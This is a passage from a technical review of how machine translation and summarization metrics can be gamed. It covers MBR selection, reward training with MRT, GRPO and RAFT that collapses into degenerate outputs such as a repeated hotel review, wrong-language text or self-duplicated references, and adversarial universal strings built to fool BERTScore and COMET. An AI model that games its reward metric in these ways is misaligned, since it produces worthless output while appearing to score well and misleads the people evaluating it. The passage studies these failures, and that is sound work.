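This remains a hypothesis because the 2024 study did not run the same selection on both a weak and a strong model and have people rate the results. Kovacs and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the metrics failed on kinds of text missing from their training data, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, and found no clear effect. They also thought that choosing different metrics was unlikely to have helped much, based on how well other metrics' scores correlated with the ratings, but they could compute those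 correlations only for translations that raters had already seen.

MetricX compares a candidate only with the pseudo-references and doesn't use the source, so a fluent invention that appears in many samples will score well. The paper suggests this as a further explanation, but it can't apply to MetricX-QE, which uses the source and no pseudo-references. Choosing outputs with MetricX-QE was still significantly worse than greedy decoding into Malayalam.

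### Checking one metric with another

Developers who know that a metric gives inflated scores to outputs it was used to select often report a different metric instead. This works only if the two metrics' errors are unrelated.

Pombal and colleagues distinguish direct metric interference, which comes from using the metric to select outputs, from indirect interference, which comes from the metric's influence on the model's training. To study the direct kind, they drew 20 candidates for each segment of the WMT 2023 test set from Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation, and chose among them by MBR decoding. From English into Chinese, selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered chrF from 43.23 to 39.75 and BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. Normally, when one system leads another by more than one COMET point, people prefer it over 90% of the time. Pombal and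 colleagues warn that this rule probably overstates the improvement when COMET was used to select the outputs.

The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse either, because a good paraphrase also shares fewer characters with the reference. Most of the other learned metrics agreed with COMET. CometKiwi rose from 81.23 to 81.95, and MetricX's error score fell from 1.40 to 1.30. BLEURT dropped slightly in this language direction, but in the other three all the learned metrics agreed with one another. Fifty candidates and a ten times larger version of Tower gave similar results.

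To find the source of the disagreement between COMET and chrF, Pombal and colleagues compared two kinds of improvement segment by segment. When they moved from Tower-v2-7B to the 70-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding (which doesn't use a metric) for both, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When they kept the small model but replaced greedy decoding with COMET selection, the two metrics still agreed on about 63% of segments, but COMET rose while chrF fell in roughly a third. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. The conflict between the system averages therefore comes from a minority of segments, and those are the ones worth showing to a human reader.

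Selection with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores similarly, though less strongly. The same distortion appeared when human ratings from WMT 2024 replaced chrF.

The same pattern appeared with language-model judges. In Chinese-to-English translation, selecting outputs with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78. Selecting with another judge, InstructScore, improved the InstructScore rating and lowered COMET to 81.00. Each judge's selections also scored slightly better on the other judge but worse on chrF.

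Shared errors are enough to produce these results. In the earlier pool of 100 similar candidates, quality has a spread of 0.3 and metric error a spread of 0.5. Suppose a second, equally accurate metric shares half of its error variance with the first, and the greedy output is 0.5 better than the average sample. The numbers are again invented, and each is an expected value relative to the average sample.

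| | Greedy output | Output selected by the first metric |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Score from the first metric | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| Score from the second metric, half its error shared | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Score from a metric with unrelated errors | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The selected output is worse than the greedy one, but the second metric scores it much higher. That score is less inflated than the first metric's, so a reader could easily mistake it for independent confirmation. Only a metric whose errors are unrelated to the first metric's ranks the two outputs correctly on average, and it needs many segments to do so because each score is noisy.

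Learned metrics resemble one another because they share training data. For single segments, COMET's scores correlate with BLEURT's at 0.75. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports that the reference-based, QE and hybrid versions of MetricX-24 all have a length bias, which a reference reduces but does not remove. Developers also use the same benchmark to choose among metrics. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) argues that WMT's standard test of metrics gives better results to those that weight accuracy over fluency in the same proportion as the test does, so new metrics end up favoring accuracy too.

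Switching to a lexical metric doesn't solve the problem either. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric agreed with people when comparing Tower-v2, whose outputs were selected with COMET, with its WMT 2024 rivals. COMET reached 0.828 even though it had picked the outputs. MetricX and CometKiwi reached 0.822, XCOMET 0.820, and chrF only 0.596. Against the strongest rivals, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, COMET was still slightly ahead at 0.678, and chrF fell to 0.456. chrF's own errors are biased against the wording that learned metrics select. Pombal and colleagues propose MINTADJUST, a statistical correction that combines several metrics.

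Interference was milder when a QE metric influenced the model only indirectly, by filtering its training data. Copies of the small model Gemma-2B were trained on 80,000 sentence pairs that a QE metric had selected from 10 million. Each copy scored best on the metric that had filtered its data. But filtering with CometKiwi also raised chrF, from 24.36 with randomly chosen data to 26.57, so at least part of that improvement was probably real. In MBR decoding, by contrast, the metric directly picks the output that evaluators will score.

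### Automatic winners in the WMT rankings

The yearly WMT competitions rank systems first by automatic metrics and then by human ratings, so they are a natural test of whether people agree with the metrics. In 2024, Tower-v2 with COMET selection ranked first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but the human rankings did not confirm this.

The same thing happened with another system in the 2025 competition. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent's Hunyuan family, ranked first in automatic evaluation for 15 of 16 language pairs. For the pairs involving Maasai and Bhojpuri, the automatic ranking used only a lexical metric. For the other 14, it combined four or five learned metrics and judges, and Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in all of them. Human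 evaluators placed it level with the best entrants in only two of those 14, English to Italian and English to Korean.

The human scores below use the 0 to 100 ESA scale. A rank range such as 4–5 means the ratings were not enough to separate the system from its neighbours. Human translations count as an entrant where WMT included them.

| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human rank | Its human score | Best machine system's score |
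|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Its developers had trained it with two reward signals, XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA, a judge prompt that they ran on the language model DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking put the system first using closely related metrics, namely a smaller XCOMET and GEMBA run on two other language models. The organisers offer this similarity as a possible explanation for the drop, but they had no version of the system trained without metrics to compare it with. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

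Egyptian Arabic is a separate problem because, as the organisers note, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. A QE metric would probably miss this error, since such metrics are seldom given the intended output language. Four systems whose automatic scores were among the best for that language pair received human scores below 4.

Metric optimisation can still produce better translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs. Cohere's Command A was entered in two versions. The organisers ran the ordinary one, and CommandA-WMT added preference training, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. Raters scored both in seven pairs where the automatic ranking used learned metrics. CommandA-WMT had the better automatic score in all seven and the higher human score in five. It lost narrowly from Czech into German (85.6 against 86.8) and badly in Egyptian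 Arabic (34.6 against 74.0). People also ranked Algharb, which used MBR decoding and a QE metric, first from English into Chinese. A better automatic score was therefore decent evidence of some improvement, but poor evidence of its size or of which system was best.

WMT also used its automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate. With 60 systems and a target of 18 per language pair, a system with an inflated score could take the place of a better one. For its next competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every submission except obviously bad outliers.

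Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, also used the 2025 ratings to test selection directly. They took eight translations of each source text, all by systems that people had rated, and measured how often a metric's first choice was also the raters' first choice. Random picking would match the raters about 12.5% of the time. From English into Chinese, six versions of CometKiwi and MetricX matched them between 14% and 18% of the time. From English into Russian, the reported figures for these metrics range from 11% to 17.5%.

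Judges that compared the translations two at a time did better. GPT-5.4 found the raters' favourite in about 20% to 22% of Chinese cases and 36% of Russian ones. The gain for Chinese is small, but the raters barely agreed with each other on that language pair. Kocmi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.23 between annotators. Interference may explain some of the metrics' failure, since many of the 2025 systems had been tuned on these metrics or related ones, which leaves few differences for the metrics to detect.

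Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) drops XCOMET and MetricX on the grounds that they no longer track human ratings well, and instead has GPT-5.6 Sol rate accuracy and fluency separately. LLM judges also led the 2026 WMT test of metrics at the system level, where the best judge's agreement with people was 0.924, according to *Hy-MT3*. But a judge is a fair check only while nobody optimises for it. In 2025 the WMT organisers included GEMBA partly to offset the advantage of systems that rerank with metrics, but some entrants had already used it as a training reward.

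## Training a generator against the metric

Most of the searches described so far left the translation model unchanged, so they could find only errors that it already made often enough to appear among a hundred or so samples. Training against the metric can find rarer errors because the program repeatedly samples outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the high scorers more probable. Developers do this to get better translations. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), for example, rewards a language model with a combination of BLEU and the QE metric CometKiwi. But if the metric overrates some kind of text, training makes the model write more of it, sometimes until it writes little else.

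### Minimum risk training

Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the human translation of each source sentence more probable. Minimum risk training (MRT) adds a second stage that uses a metric's scores, which ordinary training does not. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought the method to neural translation models to train them directly for BLEU.

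Let Δ(h, r) be the loss of an output h when the reference is r, for instance the metric's score with its sign reversed. The risk is the average loss of the model's outputs, weighted by how probable the model makes them and added up over the training sentences:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,r)}\ \sum_{h} P(h \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(h,r)$$

MRT adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize the risk, whereas MBR decoding searches the outputs of a fixed model.

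The inner sum runs over every possible translation, so nobody can compute it. Shen and colleagues therefore sampled up to 100 translations for each sentence, added the human translation, and rescaled the probabilities within this set to sum to one. Larger samples brought no significant improvement.

Write Q(h) for the rescaled probabilities, s(h) for the score, and s̄ for the average score weighted by Q. Apart from a constant factor, the direction in which training moves the parameters is

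$$\sum_{h} Q(h)\,\bigl(s(h)-\bar{s}\bigr)\,\nabla_{\theta}\log P(h \mid x;\theta)$$

Training makes outputs that score above the average more probable and those that score below it less probable, in proportion to the gap. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates that score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. If their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average score is 0.50. Training pushes up the first candidate, which scores 0.5 above the average, and pushes down the second, which scores 0.2 below it. The third gets no push because its score equals the average. Once the probabilities reach 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the average score is 0.83.

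The MRT formula uses only the metric's score for each output, so MRT works with any metric, including a large neural network that nobody understands in detail. This makes it a convenient way to search such a metric for errors.

### Group relative policy optimization

Several recent translation systems use a reinforcement-learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, describe it as learning to produce outputs that score well relative to others for the same prompt. The program samples a group of G outputs, often eight, and gives each an advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

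$$A_k = \frac{R(x,h_k)-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. To keep the model from changing too fast, it limits how much a single update can gain from changing an output's probability and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

Dividing by the standard deviation affects the search because it makes the update from a group of nearly equal translations as large as the update from a group of very different ones. If half of a group scores 0.80 and the other half 0.81, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0.30 and 0.90. Among nearly equal translations, much of the ranking comes from the metric's error.

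When developers add several rewards together, GRPO mostly optimizes the one that varies most. Ichihara and colleagues show that, for unrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence on the advantage.

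### Why training reaches texts that a pool does not contain

Suppose a model produces a certain kind of bad output once in 10,000 samples, and the metric scores it above any ordinary translation. A pool of 100 samples contains it about 1% of the time, so a researcher who reranks one such pool for each of 1,000 sentences would see it about ten times and might take it for noise.

Suppose we draw eight samples for each sentence, keep the one the metric scores highest, and train the model until it produces outputs in the same proportions as the ones we kept. We keep the bad output whenever it appears, so its share of the model's outputs, p, becomes 1 − (1 − p)⁸ after each round. Starting from 0.01%, it goes to 0.08%, 0.6%, 5%, 34% and 96%. Real training changes the model much less in each round, but the error still stays almost invisible for a long time and then takes over within a few rounds.

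A reranker starts afresh with each source, but a generator uses the same parameters for all of them. A phrase that scored well for one source therefore becomes more probable for others, and a phrase that scores well whatever the source is reinforced by every sentence in the training data. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) reports this pattern for a related task, in which a model learned to rewrite sentences to make them harder to translate. Its rewrites were varied early in training, but later it reused a few constructions that reliably lowered translation quality for many inputs.

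The search still depends on the initial generator. Training can only amplify outputs that the generator produces at least occasionally, or that it can reach by small steps through outputs that also score well. Two generators trained against the same metric can therefore learn to produce very different outputs.

### A hotel review as the translation of everything

Yan and colleagues used MRT to compare metrics. They first trained a standard Transformer model in the ordinary way for each of six directions, translating from English into German, Chinese and Finnish and from each of those into English. They then continued training each model with MRT in separate runs, each using one metric. The metrics were BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. They used UniTE, a regression metric, both with and without the source text, for a total of seven runs in each direction. They generated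 the candidate translations with beam search, using a beam of 12.

The table shows how far the scores had moved from English to German when the metric used for training reached its highest value. A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative.

| Metric used in training | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
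| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE, without the source | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| UniTE, with the source | +22% | −39% | −15% | −4% |

Training against BLEU did not raise the BLEU score further, partly because Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to choose the best model from ordinary training. Training against BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had stopped translating, and its most frequent output, given for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, was a clumsy German hotel review. The review says roughly that the hotel's location was basically excellent, the staff were largely obliging, the location above all was good, and the employees were extremely kind. One German word in it repeats a syllable, like "helphelpful" in English. A second output, which differed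 from the first in a single capital letter, appeared 386 times, so the two together account for 36% of the test set.

Yan and colleagues also measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy. The human references had an entropy of 11.55 bits, which is log₂ 3003, the value when all 3,003 sentences differ. The BLEURT-trained model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as if it had drawn every translation from about 96 equally common sentences.

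BLEURT scores this review at 0.83 or higher against unrelated references. Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation. The English–German training data contained many hotel reviews, so the model had already learned the phrases.

BLEURT's failure depended on the direction of translation:

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
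| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% |

In translation into English, training on BLEURT slightly improved BLEURT and COMET and slightly lowered BLEU. Out of English, the two runs with the largest BLEURT gains were the two that collapsed. The run into German took 5,750 training steps to reach its highest score, compared with 1,950 for BARTScore and at most 600 for any other metric in that direction. Before it collapsed, this run had improved COMET and UniTE as well as BLEURT, so a developer who stopped early would have had little reason to suspect the metric.

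BARTScore did worse as the training metric. The other metrics fell in all six directions, and BLEU dropped by at least 98% in five of them and by 8% in the sixth, Finnish to English. From German to English, the model's two most frequent outputs, which it gave 141 and 137 times, repeated "Mallorca!" and differed only in length. Yan and colleagues also tried a version of BARTScore that measures how probable the reference is given the output. Training on this version led the model to produce universal suffixes, strings it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

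COMET and UniTE were comparatively stable. Training on either one lowered BLEU in every translation direction, but scores on the other learned metrics mostly rose or changed little. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was choosing wording that differed from the reference but kept its meaning, and they conclude that these two metrics may be more robust.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence against BLEURT and BARTScore. Anyone can see that the hotel review is a bad output, but no human raters checked the outputs of the COMET and UniTE models. Yan and colleagues identified bad metrics by their disagreement with the others, and they acknowledge that this method cannot reveal a defect that all the metrics share. COMET and UniTE both build on the pretrained model XLM-RoBERTa, so each is a poor check on the other. Beam search also limited the candidates to outputs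 close to what the model already preferred.

### BLEURT training that helped

Two years earlier, BLEURT had seemed a good training signal. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) tested whether training a model on BLEURT would improve its translations or lead it to produce meaningless strings that scored well. Their models translated German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source, they took ten candidates from beam search and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest BLEURT score to the one with the lowest, by a margin that depended on the difference in reward.

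BLEURT rose for all four languages, from 0.086 to 0.155 for Russian and from 0.154 to 0.202 for Japanese. BLEU fell for three, most sharply for Japanese, from 28.8 to 20.8. Crowd workers then compared the BLEURT-trained models with the original ones for German, Russian and Japanese. They judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency, and coverage (whether anything is missing), mainly by comparing each translation with the reference.

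| | BLEURT-trained model better | Tie | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Fluency | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Coverage | 23% | 60% | 17% |

Shu and colleagues read this as a clear sign of better coverage, and the advantage appears in all three languages. But they used only 50 translations per language, so the six-percentage-point advantage amounts to about nine translations out of 150, which could easily be chance. They also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while BLEU had fallen, and judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and five worse.

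The ratings rule out a collapse, because a model that answered every sentence with a hotel review would have lost nearly every comparison. This agrees with the later study by Yan and colleagues, in which BLEURT also held up for translation into English, the only direction Shu and colleagues trained. Their search was also mild. The largest gain from training was 0.069, about a seventh of the standard deviation of scores for ordinary translations (0.48). They did notice one possible weakness in an example they constructed, where two translations that differed only in a person's surname received very different BLEURT scores.

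### Rewards that rise while translations get worse

MRT with BLEURT needs a reference for every training sentence, but QE metrics work without references, so developers can train on any text in the source language. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used QE metrics as rewards this way in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* and found that the reward often kept rising while the translations got worse, a problem usually called overoptimization.

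Their method, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), is the best-of-eight procedure from the calculation above. In each round the model produced eight translations for each of 1,024 source sentences, a QE metric scored them, and the model trained on the highest-scoring translation of each sentence. They ran 10 rounds with LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and 20 with NLLB-200-1.3B, a model built for translation among 200 languages. They tested each model with three QE metrics on two groups of language pairs, one with plentiful data and one with little, for 12 combinations in all.

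With the QE version of COMET trained on DA ratings, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations. BLEURT fell from the start in one, and rose before falling in the other two. In those two, a developer who checked an independent metric could have stopped in time. The remaining combination showed no overoptimization. Outputs with the wrong length or in the wrong language were rare in the early and middle rounds and then surged, as in the calculation. Each round scored 8,192 translations, so even a one-in-10,000 error would be expected to appear within about two rounds.

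The worst results came from NLLB on the pairs with little data. The table gives each score before and after the feedback training.

| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |

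He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language. COMET still rose by 16.5 points from Czech to Ukrainian, and its average over the four directions rose from 71.2 to 73.6. This version of COMET compares the output with a human reference, and Yan and colleagues had found COMET stable under training. He and colleagues suggest that COMET and the QE metric may both score text in the wrong language too highly because they are so similar. BLEURT was the better check here, although it was the metric that had failed in the earlier experiments.

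The generator mattered as much as the metric, because text that the metric overrates does no damage in training if the generator never produces it. LLaMA-2-7B, trained with the same QE metric on the same pairs, improved its average BLEURT from 58.6 to 69.6 and its chrF from 38.2 to 48.5.

In one Chinese-to-English example, the correct translation is a heading, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", and the QE metric gave it a reward of 2.84. The metric gave 5.60 to a version that added five rules of sensible drinking that are not in the source, and 4.58 to a German translation of the heading. Training on the highest-scoring output would teach the model to add the rules.

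The problem also occurs without RAFT. When He et al. used MRT with a QE metric as the reward, the reward again rose while quality fell.

### What MetricX-24 and xCOMET rewarded

Stronger metrics have the same problem. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO, using the largest version of MetricX-24 as the reward. They used it without reference translations because they wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations. The reward ranges from −25 for the worst translation to 0 for a perfect one. The training data covered 1,016 language directions with 250 sentences each, and the model produced eight translations of each sentence.

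LLaMAX3-8B is a model built for translation among more than 100 languages. Training it with MetricX-24 as the only reward raised the share of its outputs in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%. Its average BLEU score on translations from a set of major languages fell from 15.7 to 1.5.

Average output length fell from 83 tokens to 40, while the human references averaged 62. The original model had written too much, and the trained one apparently left things out. Part of the fall may instead come from a switch to a more common language, because a language model usually needs more tokens to write the same content in a less common language than in English.

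Liu and colleagues sorted the bad outputs into types. Three of these types occur in the model's Chinese translations of one English sentence, in which the head of Ring says the company began when he couldn't hear his doorbell from the shop in his garage.

| Failure | What the model wrote | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | A good translation, but into Japanese | −3.59 |
| Non-translation | A longer English paraphrase of the source | −0.66 |
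| Over-translation | Chinese text saying that the company's main business was to attract customers with doorbells | −3.70 |

MQM deducts five points for a single major error, and all three scores are better than that. The paraphrase, which is not a translation, came close to a perfect score.

The over-translated version is also under-translated. It adds a business model and the position of the doorbell but omits the point of the sentence, that the man couldn't hear the bell.

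Wrong-language output is the most common failure in these experiments, and a search would settle on it because the metrics can give it good scores. MetricX-24 gave −0.35 to an Italian translation of a French sentence that should have been translated into German. xCOMET gave 97.9 out of 100 to a Korean translation of a sentence that should have been translated into Chinese.

Ichihara and colleagues found a similar failure with BLEURT. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using BLEURT and a Japanese readability formula as rewards. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, while a real Japanese translation of the same source scored 0.40 and 0.69. The readability reward pushed the model towards English, and BLEURT's penalty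 for the wrong language was too small to prevent this.

In an extreme form of non-translation, the model copies the source, which preserves all of the meaning but leaves the text in the wrong language. *CAT-Translate* (2026), which describes a set of small Japanese–English models, notes that MetricX-24 gives its best score to an output that repeats the source text unchanged.

Over-translation can continue indefinitely. *PEGRL* (2026) trains translation models with CometKiwi and a lexical metric as rewards, and adds a penalty for unbounded or excessively long outputs.

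When Liu and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, it learned to write its translation, then a line announcing a Chinese translation, and then the same translation again. MetricX-24 can score a translation with or without a reference, and in both cases its input is one continuous text. The second copy appeared where a reference would be, so the metric apparently treated it as a reference that matched the translation perfectly. Liu and colleagues call this a self-generated reference. In their example, the source is a statement by USA Gymnastics and the Chinese never mentions gymnastics, yet MetricX-24 gave the doubled text −2.91 and xCOMET gave it 90 out of 100. The small model did this in all of its outputs, while two larger models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B, never did.

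## Searching for one text that scores well for every input

BLEURT's hotel review was a by-product of training translation models against a metric. A direct search needs no translation model. It looks for a single text h with the highest total score over a whole set D of sources x and references r:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\ \sum_{(x,r)\in D} M(x,h,r)$$

MBR decoding also maximises a sum of scores, but it picks a new h for each source, whereas this search picks one h for all sources. A single text used as the translation of a thousand different sentences is wrong for nearly all of them, so a high average score is an error of the metric, and no human ratings are needed to confirm it.

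The search is hard because text is made of separate tokens. COMET's vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, which gives roughly 10¹⁰⁸ possible strings of 20 tokens. With an image, a program can calculate how the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter (the gradient), and then adjust all the pixels a little to raise the score. It can do the same with a token's embedding, but the adjusted embedding usually falls between those of real tokens and matches none of them, so the result is not a string of text.

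### A full stop as the summary of everything

Researchers usually evaluate a machine-written summary by comparing it with a human-written one. ROUGE, the most common metric for this, counts shared words (ROUGE-1), shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the words in the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order (ROUGE-L). METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of the same word. Many papers add BERTScore. In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) tried to outscore good summarizers on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore with text that nobody would accept as a summary.

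Finding a text that scores well on BERTScore took almost no effort. A single full stop, compared with natural sentences under the default settings, averages about 0.892. That is higher than any of the six summarizers that Mu and Lim used for comparison, which score between 0.864 and 0.889 on the CNN/DailyMail test set of 11,490 news articles with human-written highlights.

BERTScore combines precision (how well the output's tokens match the reference) with recall (how well the reference's tokens match the output). Precision may well be high here, because nearly every reference contains a full stop. But even with a perfect precision of 1, a score of 0.892 requires a recall of about 0.81, so the average word of the reference must find a match of about 0.8 in an output that contains no words. When a wordless output scores this high, little of the scale is left for distinguishing real summaries,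 and the gap between the weakest and the best of the six summarizers is only 2.4 points out of 100.

The full stop scores zero on ROUGE, though, and adding words to it would change its BERTScore. Mu and Lim got round this by using the input limit of BERT, the pretrained model inside BERTScore, which processes at most 512 tokens. If an output begins with more than 512 tokens of symbols, the words after them don't affect its BERTScore. ROUGE counts only the words. Mu and Lim could therefore build one string for each metric and join the two.

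To find the symbols they used a genetic algorithm, which improves a group of candidates by selection and random change:

1. Make ten random strings of non-alphanumeric characters, and pick one human-written summary as the reference.
2. Score each string against that reference with BERTScore.
3. Build the next ten strings by combining parts of the high scorers and changing some characters at random.
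4. Repeat until a string reaches 0.88 or 2,000 generations have passed.
5. Score the winning string against a set of other references, find the one it matches worst, and begin again from the current string with that reference as the target.

Step 5 makes the string universal by repeatedly moving the search to the reference the current string scores worst on, which avoids adding up scores over thousands of references. The string could usually imitate almost any other sentence after fewer than ten references, and Mu and Lim stopped after about five rounds. Each round needs at most 20,000 scores and took under two hours on two virtual processor cores. The algorithm uses only the scores, so it would also work on a metric whose internals are secret.

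The words came from a separate procedure. About three quarters of the words in a human-written summary also occur in the article, so Mu and Lim trained a language model, RoBERTa, to predict whether each word of the article would appear in the summary not at all, once or twice. A simple rule then orders the predicted words by copying the longest unbroken run of them in the article, crossing those words off and repeating until the longest run left has fewer than three words. For a story about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, the resulting broken text included the fragment "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The" and scored 56.8 on ROUGE-1, against 55.5 for a good summarizer's output.

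The table shows results on the whole test set for the joined strings and four of the summarizers. The last row comes from a version that also copies runs of two words.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| T5 | 43.52 | 21.55 | 40.69 | 38.6 | 88.66 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
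| SimCLS | 46.67 | **22.15** | 43.54 | 40.5 | **88.85** |
| Symbols and fragments | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| The same, with runs of two words | **48.18** | 19.84 | **45.35** | **40.6** | 87.80 |

Both versions beat every summarizer on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Mu and Lim also give 37.5 as the METEOR score of the first version, without explaining the difference. On BERTScore, the joined string scored lower than T5, BART, SimCLS and the plain full stop. When Mu and Lim averaged each system's rank on the three metrics, the joined string came second, behind SimCLS.

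The symbol half of the string is stronger evidence against BERTScore than the fragment half is against ROUGE. The symbols mean nothing, so their BERTScore of 87.8 is plainly wrong. The fragments are ungrammatical, but they repeat much of what the article reports, which is the kind of overlap ROUGE measures. A reader could learn from them that Andrew Flintoff thinks Pietersen is running out of time. The fragments also differ from article to article, so only the symbols are a universal string.

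### From an embedding to a string that fools COMET

A string of symbols can fool BERTScore, which was not trained on human ratings. COMET is harder to fool because it learned from ratings of real translations. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text* (2025), Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai searched for one string that the 2022 version of COMET would score highly for any sentence. The paper appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text*. The researchers call the string a hub text because its embedding acts as a hub, a point close to very many others.

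Their method exploits the fact that COMET processes its inputs separately. With f for the large encoder, which turns each text into one embedding, and s for the small output layer, the score is

$$M(x,h,r) = s\big(f(x),\,f(h),\,f(r)\big)$$

The text h affects the score only through its embedding f(h), so one can first search for the best embedding and then look for a string that might produce it. For English to Japanese, Deguchi and colleagues tuned on the 2,074 sentence pairs of the WMT 2023 test set and tested on 997 pairs from 2024. For English to German, they tuned on 557 pairs and tested on 997.

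**Hub training** treats the translation's embedding as a list of adjustable numbers and freezes everything else. It starts from the average embedding of the references and uses ordinary gradient-based optimisation for 10,000 steps to raise the total score. The finished embedding averages 91.1 out of 100 on the Japanese test set and 97.1 on the German one, but it was not computed from a text, and perhaps no text could produce it.

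**Hub decoding.** To turn the hub embedding into text, they trained an inversion model to reconstruct a sentence from its embedding. They used a million Japanese sentences from the web, and about 2.4 million German ones for the other direction. The inversion is only approximate because the encoder loses information and the hub embedding doesn't resemble that of any real sentence. The model wrote 1,024 candidates, and they kept the one with the highest COMET score on the tuning pairs. In Japanese, this was an odd but readable sentence about something called "Zabaraa" that had been wondering what features it had. Its average score was 61.3, thirty points below the embedding's.

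**Local search.** They then improved the sentence one token at a time:

1. Go to the first token of the current string.
2. Put each of the 250,000 tokens of the vocabulary in its place, and add up the COMET scores of each resulting string over all the tuning pairs.
3. Keep the replacement with the highest total if it beats the current string, and move on to the next token.
4. After the last token, return to the first. Stop when a full pass changes nothing.

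The score for Japanese rose to 79.1 on the test set, but the string was no longer Japanese. It begins with a Czech word for business and mixes Burmese, Chinese, Thai and Japanese characters, with one readable phrase in the middle about delivering a strong message every time. COMET gives it 89.6 as a translation of "It's a year of transition for me."

Deguchi and colleagues compared the string with translations from M2M100, a 418-million-parameter model that translated each sentence separately. All scores below are for the 2024 test sets.

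| Output | English to Japanese: COMET | chrF | English to German: COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100's translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Hub training (no text) | 91.1 | – | 97.1 | – |
| Hub decoding | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Local search | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

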